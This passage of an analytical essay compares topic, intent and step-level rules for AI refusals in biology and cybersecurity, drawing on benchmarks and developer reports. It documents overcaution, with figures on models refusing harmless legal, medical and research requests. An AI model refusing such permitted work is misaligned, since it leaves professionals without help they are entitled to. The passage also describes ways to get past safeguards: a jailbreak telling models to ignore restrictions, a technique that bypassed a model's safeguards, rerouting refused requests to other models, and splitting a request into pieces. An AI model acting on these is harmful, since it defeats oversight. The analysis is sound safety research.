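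Half of the prompts that combined an authorisation with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused. This is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts. By the same arithmetic, only roughly 6% of all the prompts mentioned an authorisation, even though the students were under attack in a sanctioned contest.

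A more controlled experiment found a similar effect in law. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four models small enough for a law office to run on its own computers. They sent each model 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The claim significantly increased refusals in three of the four models. In two of them, it caused more refusals than a "jailbreak" opening that told the model to ignore its usual restrictions.

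Kucherenko and colleagues then used 1,652 paragraphs of facts from Swiss criminal judgments and asked the models to extract the key information. The table shows the percentage each model refused, first without the supreme-court introduction and then with it.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Apertus | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
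| Gemma 4 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

Llama refused more than two-thirds of the English paragraphs once the user claimed to work for a court, but the claim barely changed its behaviour in German. A lawyer's purpose doesn't depend on the language of the file, so Llama was not judging purpose consistently. Gemma had refused more of the first set of prompts after a legal introduction, yet it refused almost none of the court paragraphs. The effect of a stated role evidently depends a good deal on the model and the task.

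In medicine the effect can run the other way. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 22 clinical cases in two versions, one as a patient's question and one as a doctor's consultation. In one pair, a patient who is running out of a sedative and cannot see a psychiatrist for weeks asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus declined to give the patient a schedule in all five graded responses, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked.

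Across the five models Gringras could compare, the answer given to the patient scored an average of 0.38 points worse for harmful omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4. With a different AI judge, the gap was 0.22. For Claude Opus, which had graded its own answers in the first scoring, the gap with the second judge was only 0.06. The versions also differed in tone, in the presence of a treating doctor and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap reflects the whole framing, not just the job title.

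This may help explain why a profession helps in one experiment and hurts in the others. Gringras's doctors write like doctors throughout. Kucherenko and colleagues only added a claim to an otherwise unchanged prompt, which is also how a common kind of jailbreak looks. If that is the explanation, the models respond better to people who sound like professionals, which a careful impostor can learn to do. But the studies covered different fields and different models, and nobody has yet tested the two kinds of framing side by side.

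### Experiments on inferred purpose

Models form something like an estimate of what the user wants. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, that runs from adversarial to benign user intent. A prompt's position along that direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse, and shifting the position changed the refusal rate. Random shifts of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did shifts along a direction for the user's gender.

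Inferred intent therefore affects whether that model refuses, but doesn't fully determine it, because the refusal rate levelled off above zero however benign the researchers made the user appear. They also found that four safety-related directions pointed almost the same way, and used intent to represent them all, so the experiment can't show whether the model was judging the person's purpose or something closely related, such as how dangerous the question sounded.

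Several experiments suggest that the estimate is affected by things that have little to do with purpose. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) sent eight deployed systems the same cybersecurity request, either with no history or after an invented exchange in which the assistant had accepted or refused. The systems complied less often after an invented refusal than in the other two cases. An earlier refusal might be weak evidence that something is wrong, but it might equally have been a false positive, in which case one mistake makes the next more likely.

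In the same experiments, breaking a request into a series of smaller ones reduced compliance overall, though not for every model. This result is compatible with the Iranian case, because the Iranian actor spread the pieces over separate sessions, where a model could not process them together.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) gave models factual questions along with a description of the person asking. The researchers examined 2,000 examples in which an irrelevant description changed whether the answer was correct. In 229 of them, the model withheld information it could have provided because of the intent it attributed to the person. One model answered a question about Parkinson's disease when the asker was anonymous but refused to answer it for a retiree because it assumed the retiree wanted medical advice. In another 65 examples, models refused neutral questions because of the person's apparent traits.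 For example, a model refused a "skilled safecracker" who asked about something unrelated to safes. Because the researchers chose examples where the answers had diverged, these counts can't be used to estimate how often models fail in these ways.

For biology, the best recent evidence comes from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that hide a hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one routine task, the user requests molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. In one hidden-hazard task, the user requests help producing an unnamed protein, and only someone who examines its sequence can tell that it is a toxin. A system that checked more than the wording of a request would refuse the hidden-hazard tasks more often than the routine ones.

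Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and agent software did the opposite. They refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hidden hazards. The combinations that refused more of one group also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that surface wording triggered the refusals in both groups. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model did any reasoning. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. This improvement is tentative because the filters let so few tasks through.

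By design, the routine tasks tend to contain alarming words and the hidden-hazard tasks are written without them, so the benchmark resembles requests from a careful attacker more than ordinary traffic. It also tests whether a system notices dangerous material, which is only one clue to purpose. None of these experiments includes real people known to have had harmful aims, so the results give a fair idea of how often systems misjudge honest users but almost no idea of how often they recognise dishonest ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a model should learn to judge its answer instead of the asker.

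### Five biology cases from September 2026

Anthropic's misuse report shows how a developer handles the same problem with real users and much more information. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. All five involved evading Anthropic's regional restrictions.

| Research | What else Anthropic cited | What its biology classifiers did |
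|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal on chikungunya gain-of-function | Planned for a military institute; an access platform that hid users' location and content | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | US servers and an email service that hid the user's identity | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant proposal on how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers, working through anonymising servers | Allowed it |
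| Atlas of venom peptides, with software to optimise them | A state-supported programme; export-controlled toxins | Largely allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins | A national programme; deliberately vague progress reports | Largely allowed it |

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier blocked the request in May 2026. The application proposed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that similar research could lead to better vaccines, but it was worried enough by the combination of this content and a military institute to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Later documents from the same research described the changes to the virus as losses of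 function instead of gains.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reported that the company had found no concrete case of a scientist using its technology for an outright malicious purpose.

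The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, presents such attempts as fact. The article itself is more carefully worded and includes a remark by Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. Anthropic similarly takes openly malicious requests as a sign that the person isn't very sophisticated. A rule that relies on visible intent will therefore mostly catch the less capable attackers.

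So Anthropic acted without knowing the real purpose. It relied on concealment together with sensitive content, and in the first case also on the institution. It attributes the bans in the venom and toxin cases to breaches of its regional policy, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for.

### Whether concealment is a fair proxy

Innocent people seem to have less to hide, so concealment can be evidence of a harmful purpose, but the strength of that evidence depends on what a person conceals. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in certain countries, so a scientist there has to hide their location to use it, whether they study crop diseases or weapons. A hidden location therefore shows that these scientists broke the company's rules, but not what they wanted to use Claude for.

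Anthropic's own figures support this. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If those institutions are in countries where Claude isn't available, the scientists doing civilian work were also evading the restrictions.

Hiding the content of the research is stronger evidence of a harmful purpose. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, an instruction unrelated to regional access. But scientists are also vague when they fear that a rival will publish first, or when a funder demands secrecy. Passing refused requests to another model may also be innocent. A researcher whose harmless requests kept being refused would also do this, and the platform's developer described the code to Claude as a remedy for excessive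 refusals.

The affiliation with a military institute also settles little about purpose. Armies pay for vaccines against diseases their soldiers may catch, and the Biological Weapons Convention expressly permits protective work. Such an affiliation can still reasonably prompt an investigation, as it did here.

Concealment is a fair reason to ban an account, since the users had agreed to terms and broken them, but it is a poor measure of harmful purpose. It makes honest scientists in excluded countries look suspicious, and it would miss a weapons researcher in a permitted country who used a real name and a university email address.

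Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. But checking credentials alone would not have resolved these five cases, because Anthropic already accepted that the people involved were working scientists. Its doubts were about what their institutions would do with the results.

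## Defining hazard by specific procedural steps

A developer can examine an answer without knowing what a virologist will do with it. Under a step-level definition, an answer is hazardous if it supplies a step that a harmful project needs and that is hard to get elsewhere. Telling someone where to get disposable gloves does not qualify, because anyone can buy them, even though a weapons laboratory needs them. Explaining an obscure method of grafting orchids does not qualify either, since the method may be hard to find but no weapon depends on it.

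### Stages, steps and levels of detail

A stage is a large part of a project, such as production. A step is one task within a stage. The level of detail is how fully an answer describes that task, from a mention in half a sentence to quantities, timings and the signs that something has gone wrong.

Confusing stages, steps and level of detail leads to bad rules. A rule that blocks whole stages, such as "production", also blocks much of the microbiology that vaccine makers use every day, so it is in effect a topic rule. If a rule lists steps but ignores detail, a historian who asks about the Soviet weapons programme gets no answer, because any account of it mentions that scientists grew microbes in bulk.

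The rule Step(a) therefore needs a threshold. Let L be the list of hazardous steps, let d(a, k) be the level of detail at which answer a describes step k, and let τ(k) be the lowest level that would really help an attacker. Then

Step(a) = 1 if d(a, k) ≥ τ(k) for at least one step k on L.

The level of detail that makes information hazardous can differ from step to step. A brief mention helps if the main difficulty is knowing that something is possible, but only a working protocol helps if everyone knows what has to happen and few people can do it.

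Entries on L have to name a material as well as an operation, because producing a protein is routine work and whether it is dangerous depends on the protein. The hidden-hazard tasks of Wintermute and colleagues, for example, resemble real research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. A step-level definition for biology thus contains a small list of subjects, but a listed subject leads to a block only when combined with a particular operation.

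*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) separates requests that models should refuse from those they should answer by level of detail. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts by hand. Under its standard, models should refuse 398 of the prompts when an ordinary user sends them and answer the other 144. The prompts to answer include requests for general or commonly known information about risky subjects, while those to refuse include requests for detailed methods. Some prompts don't name the microbe or toxin, so a model can't pass by reacting to names.

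### Stage models of biological and cyber threats

A developer first needs a model of how a harmful project proceeds in order to compile a list of steps. Researchers who engineer organisms usually work in a cycle. They design a change, build it, test the result and use what they learn in the next design. A threat model for biology adds an ideation stage before the cycle, in which someone decides to seek a weapon and chooses an agent, and a release stage after it.

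*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses five stages instead: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This sequence follows the material as someone obtains it, multiplies it and makes it usable. It suits a known pathogen, which nobody has to design, whereas the engineering cycle suits a new one. The choice of framework affects which steps a developer thinks to list. For example, the five stages have no obvious place for learning from a failed test, although the paper evaluates troubleshooting separately.

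A break-in to a computer network starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what software the target runs. The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, writes or obtains an exploit for it, and uses the exploit to get in. Post-exploitation covers everything after entry, such as reaching other machines, keeping access, and stealing or destroying data.

For most biological steps, a model can only give instructions, which a person must then carry out at a laboratory bench. In computing, the model can often carry out the step itself, so a step-level rule has to examine the commands it runs as well as its written answers. This difference is already shrinking. Marshall and colleagues note that one recent benchmark tests whether models can program liquid-handling laboratory robots.

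### A bacterial threat in 117 tasks

Stages are much too broad to serve as entries on L. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to get from stages to steps. It covers only bacterial weapons and divides the threat into levels.

| Level | Meaning | Number | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad area of activity, such as production | 9 | Yes |
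| Element | A part of a category | 27 | In part |
| Task | A specific activity within an element | 117 | Samples only |
| Query | A question someone might ask to complete a task | 1,361 | Samples only |

Ten biosecurity experts identified the tasks involved in an attack and marked each as essential or merely helpful. They also recorded whether each task arises in every attack or only with certain bacteria, aims or routes.

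Ackerman and colleagues addressed scarcity by filtering queries. Seven experts and eight people without much biological training wrote 2,991 questions. The researchers removed those that were easy to answer without AI, along with duplicates, unclear questions and questions about terrorism in general, which left fewer than half. They then planned to turn the remaining queries into prompts, try them on ordinary search tools, and keep those the tools could not easily answer. This is about as close as anyone has come to a practical test of "hard to get elsewhere", although it measures only what a search can find, and an attacker might also ask a colleague or use a different model.

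The scheme includes many steps that a biology filter would miss. Of its 117 tasks, 35 involve deciding to seek a weapon, choosing a target or keeping the plan secret. A developer who defines hazard by topic would need a very broad topic to cover them.

But a list of what an attacker needs doesn't settle what to remove. Much of what a bacterial weapon requires is ordinary laboratory work, and several of the sample questions would fit into an undergraduate course. Ackerman and colleagues accept that the prompts most useful to an unskilled attacker may be identical to an honest beginner's. They also note that, as far as they know, nobody on the project has planned or carried out a biological attack, so the list relies on past cases and deduction. The scheme also leaves the developer to set τ(k) for every task.

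### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI built GPT-5, released in August 2025, to take account of how detailed an answer is. Under the company's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, models had to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. The newer policy is based on whether a response materially lowers the barrier to harm. Under it, a model may explain in broad terms how car thieves commonly work, but may not coach anyone in stealing a car.

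Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers that another model wrote after consulting the relevant policy. The examples cover three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward is

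r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a detailed answer to a dual-use question is completely helpful but clearly breaks the policy (h = 1, s = 0). A general overview complies and helps a good deal (h = 0.7, s = 1), and a polite refusal complies and helps a little (h = 0.3, s = 1). Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, so training favours the overview. However, multiplication does not impose a strict limit, because an answer with slightly too much detail (h = 1, s = 0.8) would receive 0.8, more than the overview. Whether training leads a model to exceed the policy's limit depends on how steeply s falls near that limit.

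Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. For a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, which were meant to differ only in the safety method. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which is also stronger in other respects.

On prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for dual-use prompts and 10 for malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it roughly unchanged elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety advice 2.

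Yuan and colleagues used 620 prompts for biology. Fully detailed answers to many of them could help someone cause harm, while others only looked risky. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe and the new method was about half a point more helpful. An automated grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This result is the most relevant to a step-level definition, because a model that still makes mistakes but supplies less usable detail is safer. However, this comparison was not the controlled one, and the two models differed in many other respects.

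Human reviewers also judged pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled versions | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a partial check on the policy as well as the models. But OpenAI chose them for their record in general office-type work, and few people with that background could tell whether a paragraph of virology would get an attacker past a real obstacle.

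The resulting rule also depends partly on intent, because the model should refuse a user who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even when the policy would allow the information. This exception is sensible because it barely affects honest users, although a careful attacker will never trigger it. Some research also keeps refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that judges safety by the output, but its own method still refuses the same requests and only makes the refusals more constructive.

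### Finding a software flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic distinguishes between two neighbouring steps in a cyberattack. Its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the end of June, classed searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and building an exploit chain as clearly harmful. The classifiers blocked both then. Since September, Anthropic has allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

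There is good reason to draw the line at exploit development, because an attacker always needs an exploit and a defender often doesn't. Both have to find the flaw, but the defender's aim is to repair it.

The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it often, but not always, separates defenders from attackers. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to persuade someone to fix it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, routinely use exploits, yet Anthropic still redirects their work on Fable 5.1 to its weaker Opus models. It also redirects "binary-based" scanning, or searching a compiled program for flaws without its source code, even though this is finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Anthropic calls this work dual-use and doesn't explain further. One likely reason is that the people who maintain a program usually have its source code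 and attackers often don't, in which case this part of the rule is a way of judging who is asking.

A case from June shows how hard it can be to separate hazardous steps from harmless ones. Researchers at Amazon found a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities. For one of them, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Such demonstrations are commonly used as evidence that a flaw exists, but they are also simple exploits. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The demonstration was therefore not hazardous under a definition that requires scarcity. Anthropic, which was trying to get export controls on Fable 5 lifted, still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would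 also flag harmless coding work more often.

Scarcity can also be a reason to restrict finding vulnerabilities, the step that Fable 5.1 is allowed to help with. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which shared its weights with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who used a model this strong to find an obscure flaw could then get the exploit from a less restricted model or a human specialist. In that case, finding the flaw would be both necessary and hard to do elsewhere. The better argument for allowing this step is that a maintainer who finds and repairs a flaw removes it for every attacker. That argument is strong for software that is repaired promptly, but much weaker for old equipment that nobody updates.

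Anthropic credits this change with only part of the 60% reduction in false positives, so the figure is little evidence of the value of this particular line. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. That is a different measure, because interventions can be correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The comparison is with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. If those are the safeguards Anthropic tightened in July, some of the improvement only reverses that tightening.

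The old rule clearly had a drawback. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

### Troubleshooting questions

A vaccine developer whose weakened virus grows poorly may need the same advice as someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. If so, a rule based only on the content of the answer cannot distinguish the two requests.

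This matters because troubleshooting may be one of the most valuable kinds of help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, includes a sample threat model in which a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make a dangerous agent. The sample assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, and it uses troubleshooting questions to test whether a model could help them overcome it. Troubleshooting advice can also be very scarce. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that human experts average only 22% on one set of virology troubleshooting questions, and it uses another set whose answers may require tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers.

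Direct evidence that models help people in the laboratory is weaker. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that they helped somewhat with individual subtasks. The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow. Current models are also considerably stronger than those tested.

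The best response to this is for a developer to restrict L to problems that are specific to a few dangerous agents and a few difficult operations. L can leave out contaminated cultures, for example, because they have much the same causes in a brewery, a hospital and a weapons laboratory, and advice about them is easy to find in textbooks. The model can then answer most laboratory questions, which a rule against virology would prevent.

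Even a careful list of hazardous steps will lead models to refuse some legitimate users. Marshall and colleagues divide the prompts that models should refuse into 249 on the most dangerous topics and 149 on dual-use methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. They recommend that verified researchers get answers to the 149. By their own judgement, more than a third of the refusals they want would be wrong for some legitimate users. They chose this mix of prompts themselves, so the proportion can't be applied to real traffic, but a step-level list still needs a separate rule about users' identity.

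A general answer serves these users poorly. A vaccine developer, for example, already knows the usual reasons a virus grows badly and is asking about an unusual one.

### Harmless steps that add up

An attacker can also split a project into requests that are not on the list, much as the group in Yemen split its missile software across separate sessions. Ackerman and colleagues describe how the same problem can make test results misleading. A model that fails 75% of the questions in a benchmark looks fairly safe, but the 25% it answers may together give nearly complete instructions for one task.

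The strongest reply is that a developer doesn't have to block every step. Suppose a project has five essential steps, and an attacker with a model's help has a 90% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of completing all five. If the developer withholds help with one difficult step and the attacker's chance at that step falls to 10%, the overall chance falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. The model still helps with the other four steps, but the attacker can't complete the project without getting the difficult one from another source.

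This argument holds only if every route passes through the blocked step. If another route works 80% of the time, the overall chance recovers to about 52%. Ackerman and colleagues found many such alternatives, along with feedback loops, so they call their framework a "schema" rather than the usual "chain". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls both the safeguards on AI models and the oversight of companies that synthesise DNA "critical choke points". It also recommends defences at several steps, because no single measure is enough. A developer who blocks only one step is partly relying on other people to guard the alternatives.

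Blocking a bottleneck does not stop a model from saving an attacker time. An attacker who could have found every fact alone may still save months if a model collects the facts and puts them in order. Ackerman and colleagues count this as uplift, but a list of individual steps omits it. The natural remedy is to list assembly as a separate step, so that turning scattered facts into an ordered plan for a weapon counts as hazardous even when each fact is public.

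A developer can also apply the rule to everything a user has received so far. If A is the combined content of answers a₁ to aₙ, the test becomes Step(A) instead of Step(aₙ). This catches someone who asks for a protocol one line at a time. It fails when the person spreads the questions over several accounts or takes each one to whichever company's model will answer it, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage". They want developers to agree on a minimum set of refusals so that people can't get from one model what another refuses.

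AI agents make it more important to consider how steps combine. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI systems that use software tools, recommends testing the individual steps of a pathway to harm so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. It also recommends comparing the model with humans to show what it adds to what people can already do. A developer could use such results to decide which steps are the bottlenecks. Without them, the choice of steps depends almost entirely on expert opinion.

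### Publishing the list

Publishing a detailed list is riskiest when hazard is defined by procedural step, because a list that better identifies what an attacker lacks would also be more useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in WMDP by writing questions about neighbouring knowledge, but this made their definition much less precise.

Ackerman and colleagues published their nine categories but restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because it could serve as a blueprint. After a separate review, they also withheld the details of the last four categories. A marking scheme can also reveal too much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used an AI model to help them plan the reconstruction of a virus. The graders used 14 weighted indicators covering different stages of the protocol, and the evaluators took steps to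 keep the indicators from giving away useful information.

In biology, announcing which steps are restricted can reveal where the obstacles are. This problem is much smaller in computer security. Anthropic can announce that Fable 5.1 will find vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, because every attacker already knows that an exploit is necessary.

A workable compromise is to publish the categories, the method of choosing steps and the measured error rates, and to let vetted outside experts examine the list. Marshall and colleagues do some of this by offering their prompts to AI developers for testing before release and maintaining a public tracker of how often models refuse. The tracker lets outsiders compare models' refusal rates, but an honest scientist still can't check whether a planned question is on the list, or argue that it shouldn't be.

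A private list also becomes less secret with use, because each refusal reveals something about it. Someone who sends many similar questions could gradually work out which steps a developer considers critical. The safety margin gives some protection, because when a classifier also blocks many harmless requests close to the line, a refusal is weaker evidence that the asker has found a hazardous step. Narrowing the margin to help honest users therefore makes the list easier to reconstruct.

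## How the three definitions sort the same professional questions

If each rule is applied perfectly, the topic rule blocks nine of the ten test questions, the intent rule blocks none and the step rule blocks at most three. These counts depend on what each rule covers. In this comparison, the topic rule blocks any request that involves virology, toxicology, synthetic chemistry, biological weapons, malware or software vulnerabilities. The intent rule blocks a request when its wording or the rest of the conversation suggests a harmful purpose. The step rule blocks exploit writing and detailed instructions for a few difficult operations on a few dangerous agents.

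| Question | Help to an attacker | Topic rule | Intent rule | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Student: what mitochondria do | None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Clinician: an orthopoxvirus test result | Almost none | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 3. Bioinformatician: aligning influenza genomes | Little | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 4. Vaccine developer: a weakened virus that grows poorly | Depends on the virus and the fault | Block | Allow | Block if both are on the list |
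| 5. Toxicologist: how organophosphates act, and treatment | Little | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 6. Process chemist: replacing a hazardous reagent | Little for most products | **Block** | Allow | Allow unless the product is on the list |
| 7. Historian: the Soviet weapons programme | Little | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 8. Incident responder: what a malware sample does | Little | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
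| 9. Administrator: whether a published flaw affects a server | Little | **Block** | Allow | Allow |
| 10. Virologist: a grant proposal on transmissibility | Disputed | Block | Allow | Depends on the detail requested |

The seven entries in bold are clear definition errors, because the blocked answer would add little to what an attacker can already do.

The intent rule looks faultless here only because all ten askers are honest and write in neutral terms. An attacker who copies the vaccine developer's wording gets the same answer. If that answer is hazardous, the rule has produced a false negative, which can't be detected using only honest questions. Assuming that the rules are applied perfectly also favours the step rule. Recognising that a question concerns a virus is fairly easy, but deciding whether an answer supplies a listed step requires seeing the answer and knowing enough biology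 to judge it.

### The clinician, the historian and the toxicologist

These three professionals ask about dangerous subjects, but the answers they need contain nothing that an attacker lacks. The clinician wants to know whether a patient is infected. The toxicologist wants to know how a poison acts and how to save someone exposed to it, while an attacker has difficulty making and delivering the poison. The historian wants to know who ran the Soviet programme, what it was for and how it ended.

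A developer could keep the topic rule and add exceptions, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5 interpret lab results. That exception covers the clinician's question, but the toxicologist then needs another for treatment and the historian needs one for history. All of these questions can be answered without operational detail, so each exception makes the topic rule behave more like a step rule.

The best argument for blocking the historian is that, after an overview of the programme, the next question might be how its scientists overcame a particular production problem. A step rule correctly allows the overview and blocks the follow-up, but only if the system detects the change. A topic rule blocks both, so the system doesn't need to detect it. I think this is a weak reason to refuse the overview, since a history book contains it, but it does explain why a developer with an unreliable classifier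 might prefer the cruder rule.

### The vaccine developer and the grant proposal

The step rule allows the vaccine developer's question if the fault is an ordinary one, such as contamination. It blocks the question if the fault is specific to a dangerous virus, which is correct until someone verifies who is asking. The topic rule blocks the question in both cases, and the intent rule allows it in both.

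Informed people disagree about the grant proposal even when they agree on the facts. Some argue that a proposal describes aims and reasons, contains no working protocol, and resembles the introductions of many published papers. Others argue that choosing which experiments to run is a hard step, and that a weapons programme would value a good choice. Funders face the same question. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, is meant to help them review research proposals before funding them. A funder can ask the applicant for changes, but a model given one paragraph can hardly do that.

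The disagreement shrinks once the request is more specific. A virologist who has already chosen the experiments and wants clearer English gets little scientific help from the model, but one who asks which changes to a virus are worth studying gets the kind of help that critics worry about. A step rule can allow the editing and block the suggestions, whereas a topic rule treats both requests alike. Some disagreement will remain because people also differ on how much risk useful research justifies. Wintermute and colleagues make this point about refusals in general, and argue that a benchmark cannot set one correct pattern of refusal for every setting.

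### Fifty harmful requests in a million

The sorting table gives each question equal weight, but harmful requests are probably very rare in real use. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests and 50 of them are harmful. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
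| Topic | 20%, about 200,000 | 98%, or 49 | 1 | about 4,100 |
| Intent | 2%, about 20,000 | 50%, or 25 | 25 | about 800 |
| Step | 0.5%, about 5,000 | 80%, or 40 | 10 | about 125 |

Nearly all the requests that each of these rules blocks are legitimate. Fewer than 1% of blocked requests are harmful even under the step rule, which blocks only one legitimate request in 200.

The step rule beats the intent rule outright, since it blocks fewer legitimate requests and misses fewer harmful ones. Whether it beats the topic rule depends on the cost of a miss. Let M be the number of needless blocks that together do as much harm as one miss. The total costs, measured in needless blocks, are then

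- topic rule: 200,000 + M
- intent rule: 20,000 + 25M
- step rule: 5,000 + 10M
- no rule: 50M.

Moving from the step rule to the topic rule catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 195,000 more legitimate ones, which is worthwhile only if M exceeds about 21,700. The step rule is best when M is between 125 and 21,700, and blocking nothing is better when M is below 125.

Reasonable estimates of M could fall on either side of 21,700, because nobody knows to within a factor of 100 how likely a miss is to lead to an attack. Suppose that a needless block wastes $10 of a researcher's time and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If one miss in a million leads to an attack, the expected damage from a miss is $10,000, so M is 1,000 and the step rule is better. If one miss in 10,000 leads to an attack, M is 100,000 and the topic rule is better.

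If 500 requests in the million were harmful instead of 50, the topic rule would become worthwhile once M passed about 2,200. The calculation favours the topic rule by treating every needless block as equally bad. That rule's 200,000 blocks would fall largely on the same virologists and toxicologists, some of whom would have to stop using the model for their work.

### Tests that label prompts by subject

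Measured error rates could replace the invented ones, but every benchmark has to label which prompts a model should refuse, and those labels depend on a definition of hazard. *RefusalBench*, written by employees of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, labels its main set by subject. The set has 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in each triple describe the same protein-design task in similar terms and differ mainly in the target. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human receptor in one prompt, a tuberculosis protein in another and a bacterial toxin in the third.

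Fixed rules assign each target to a tier. The benign tier contains human proteins with no security flag. The borderline tier contains proteins from organisms that require a high-containment laboratory or appear on a World Health Organization priority list. The dual-use tier contains toxins, organisms that require the highest containment and organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Because the task stays the same within a triple, a difference in refusal rates is good evidence that the model reacted to the target.

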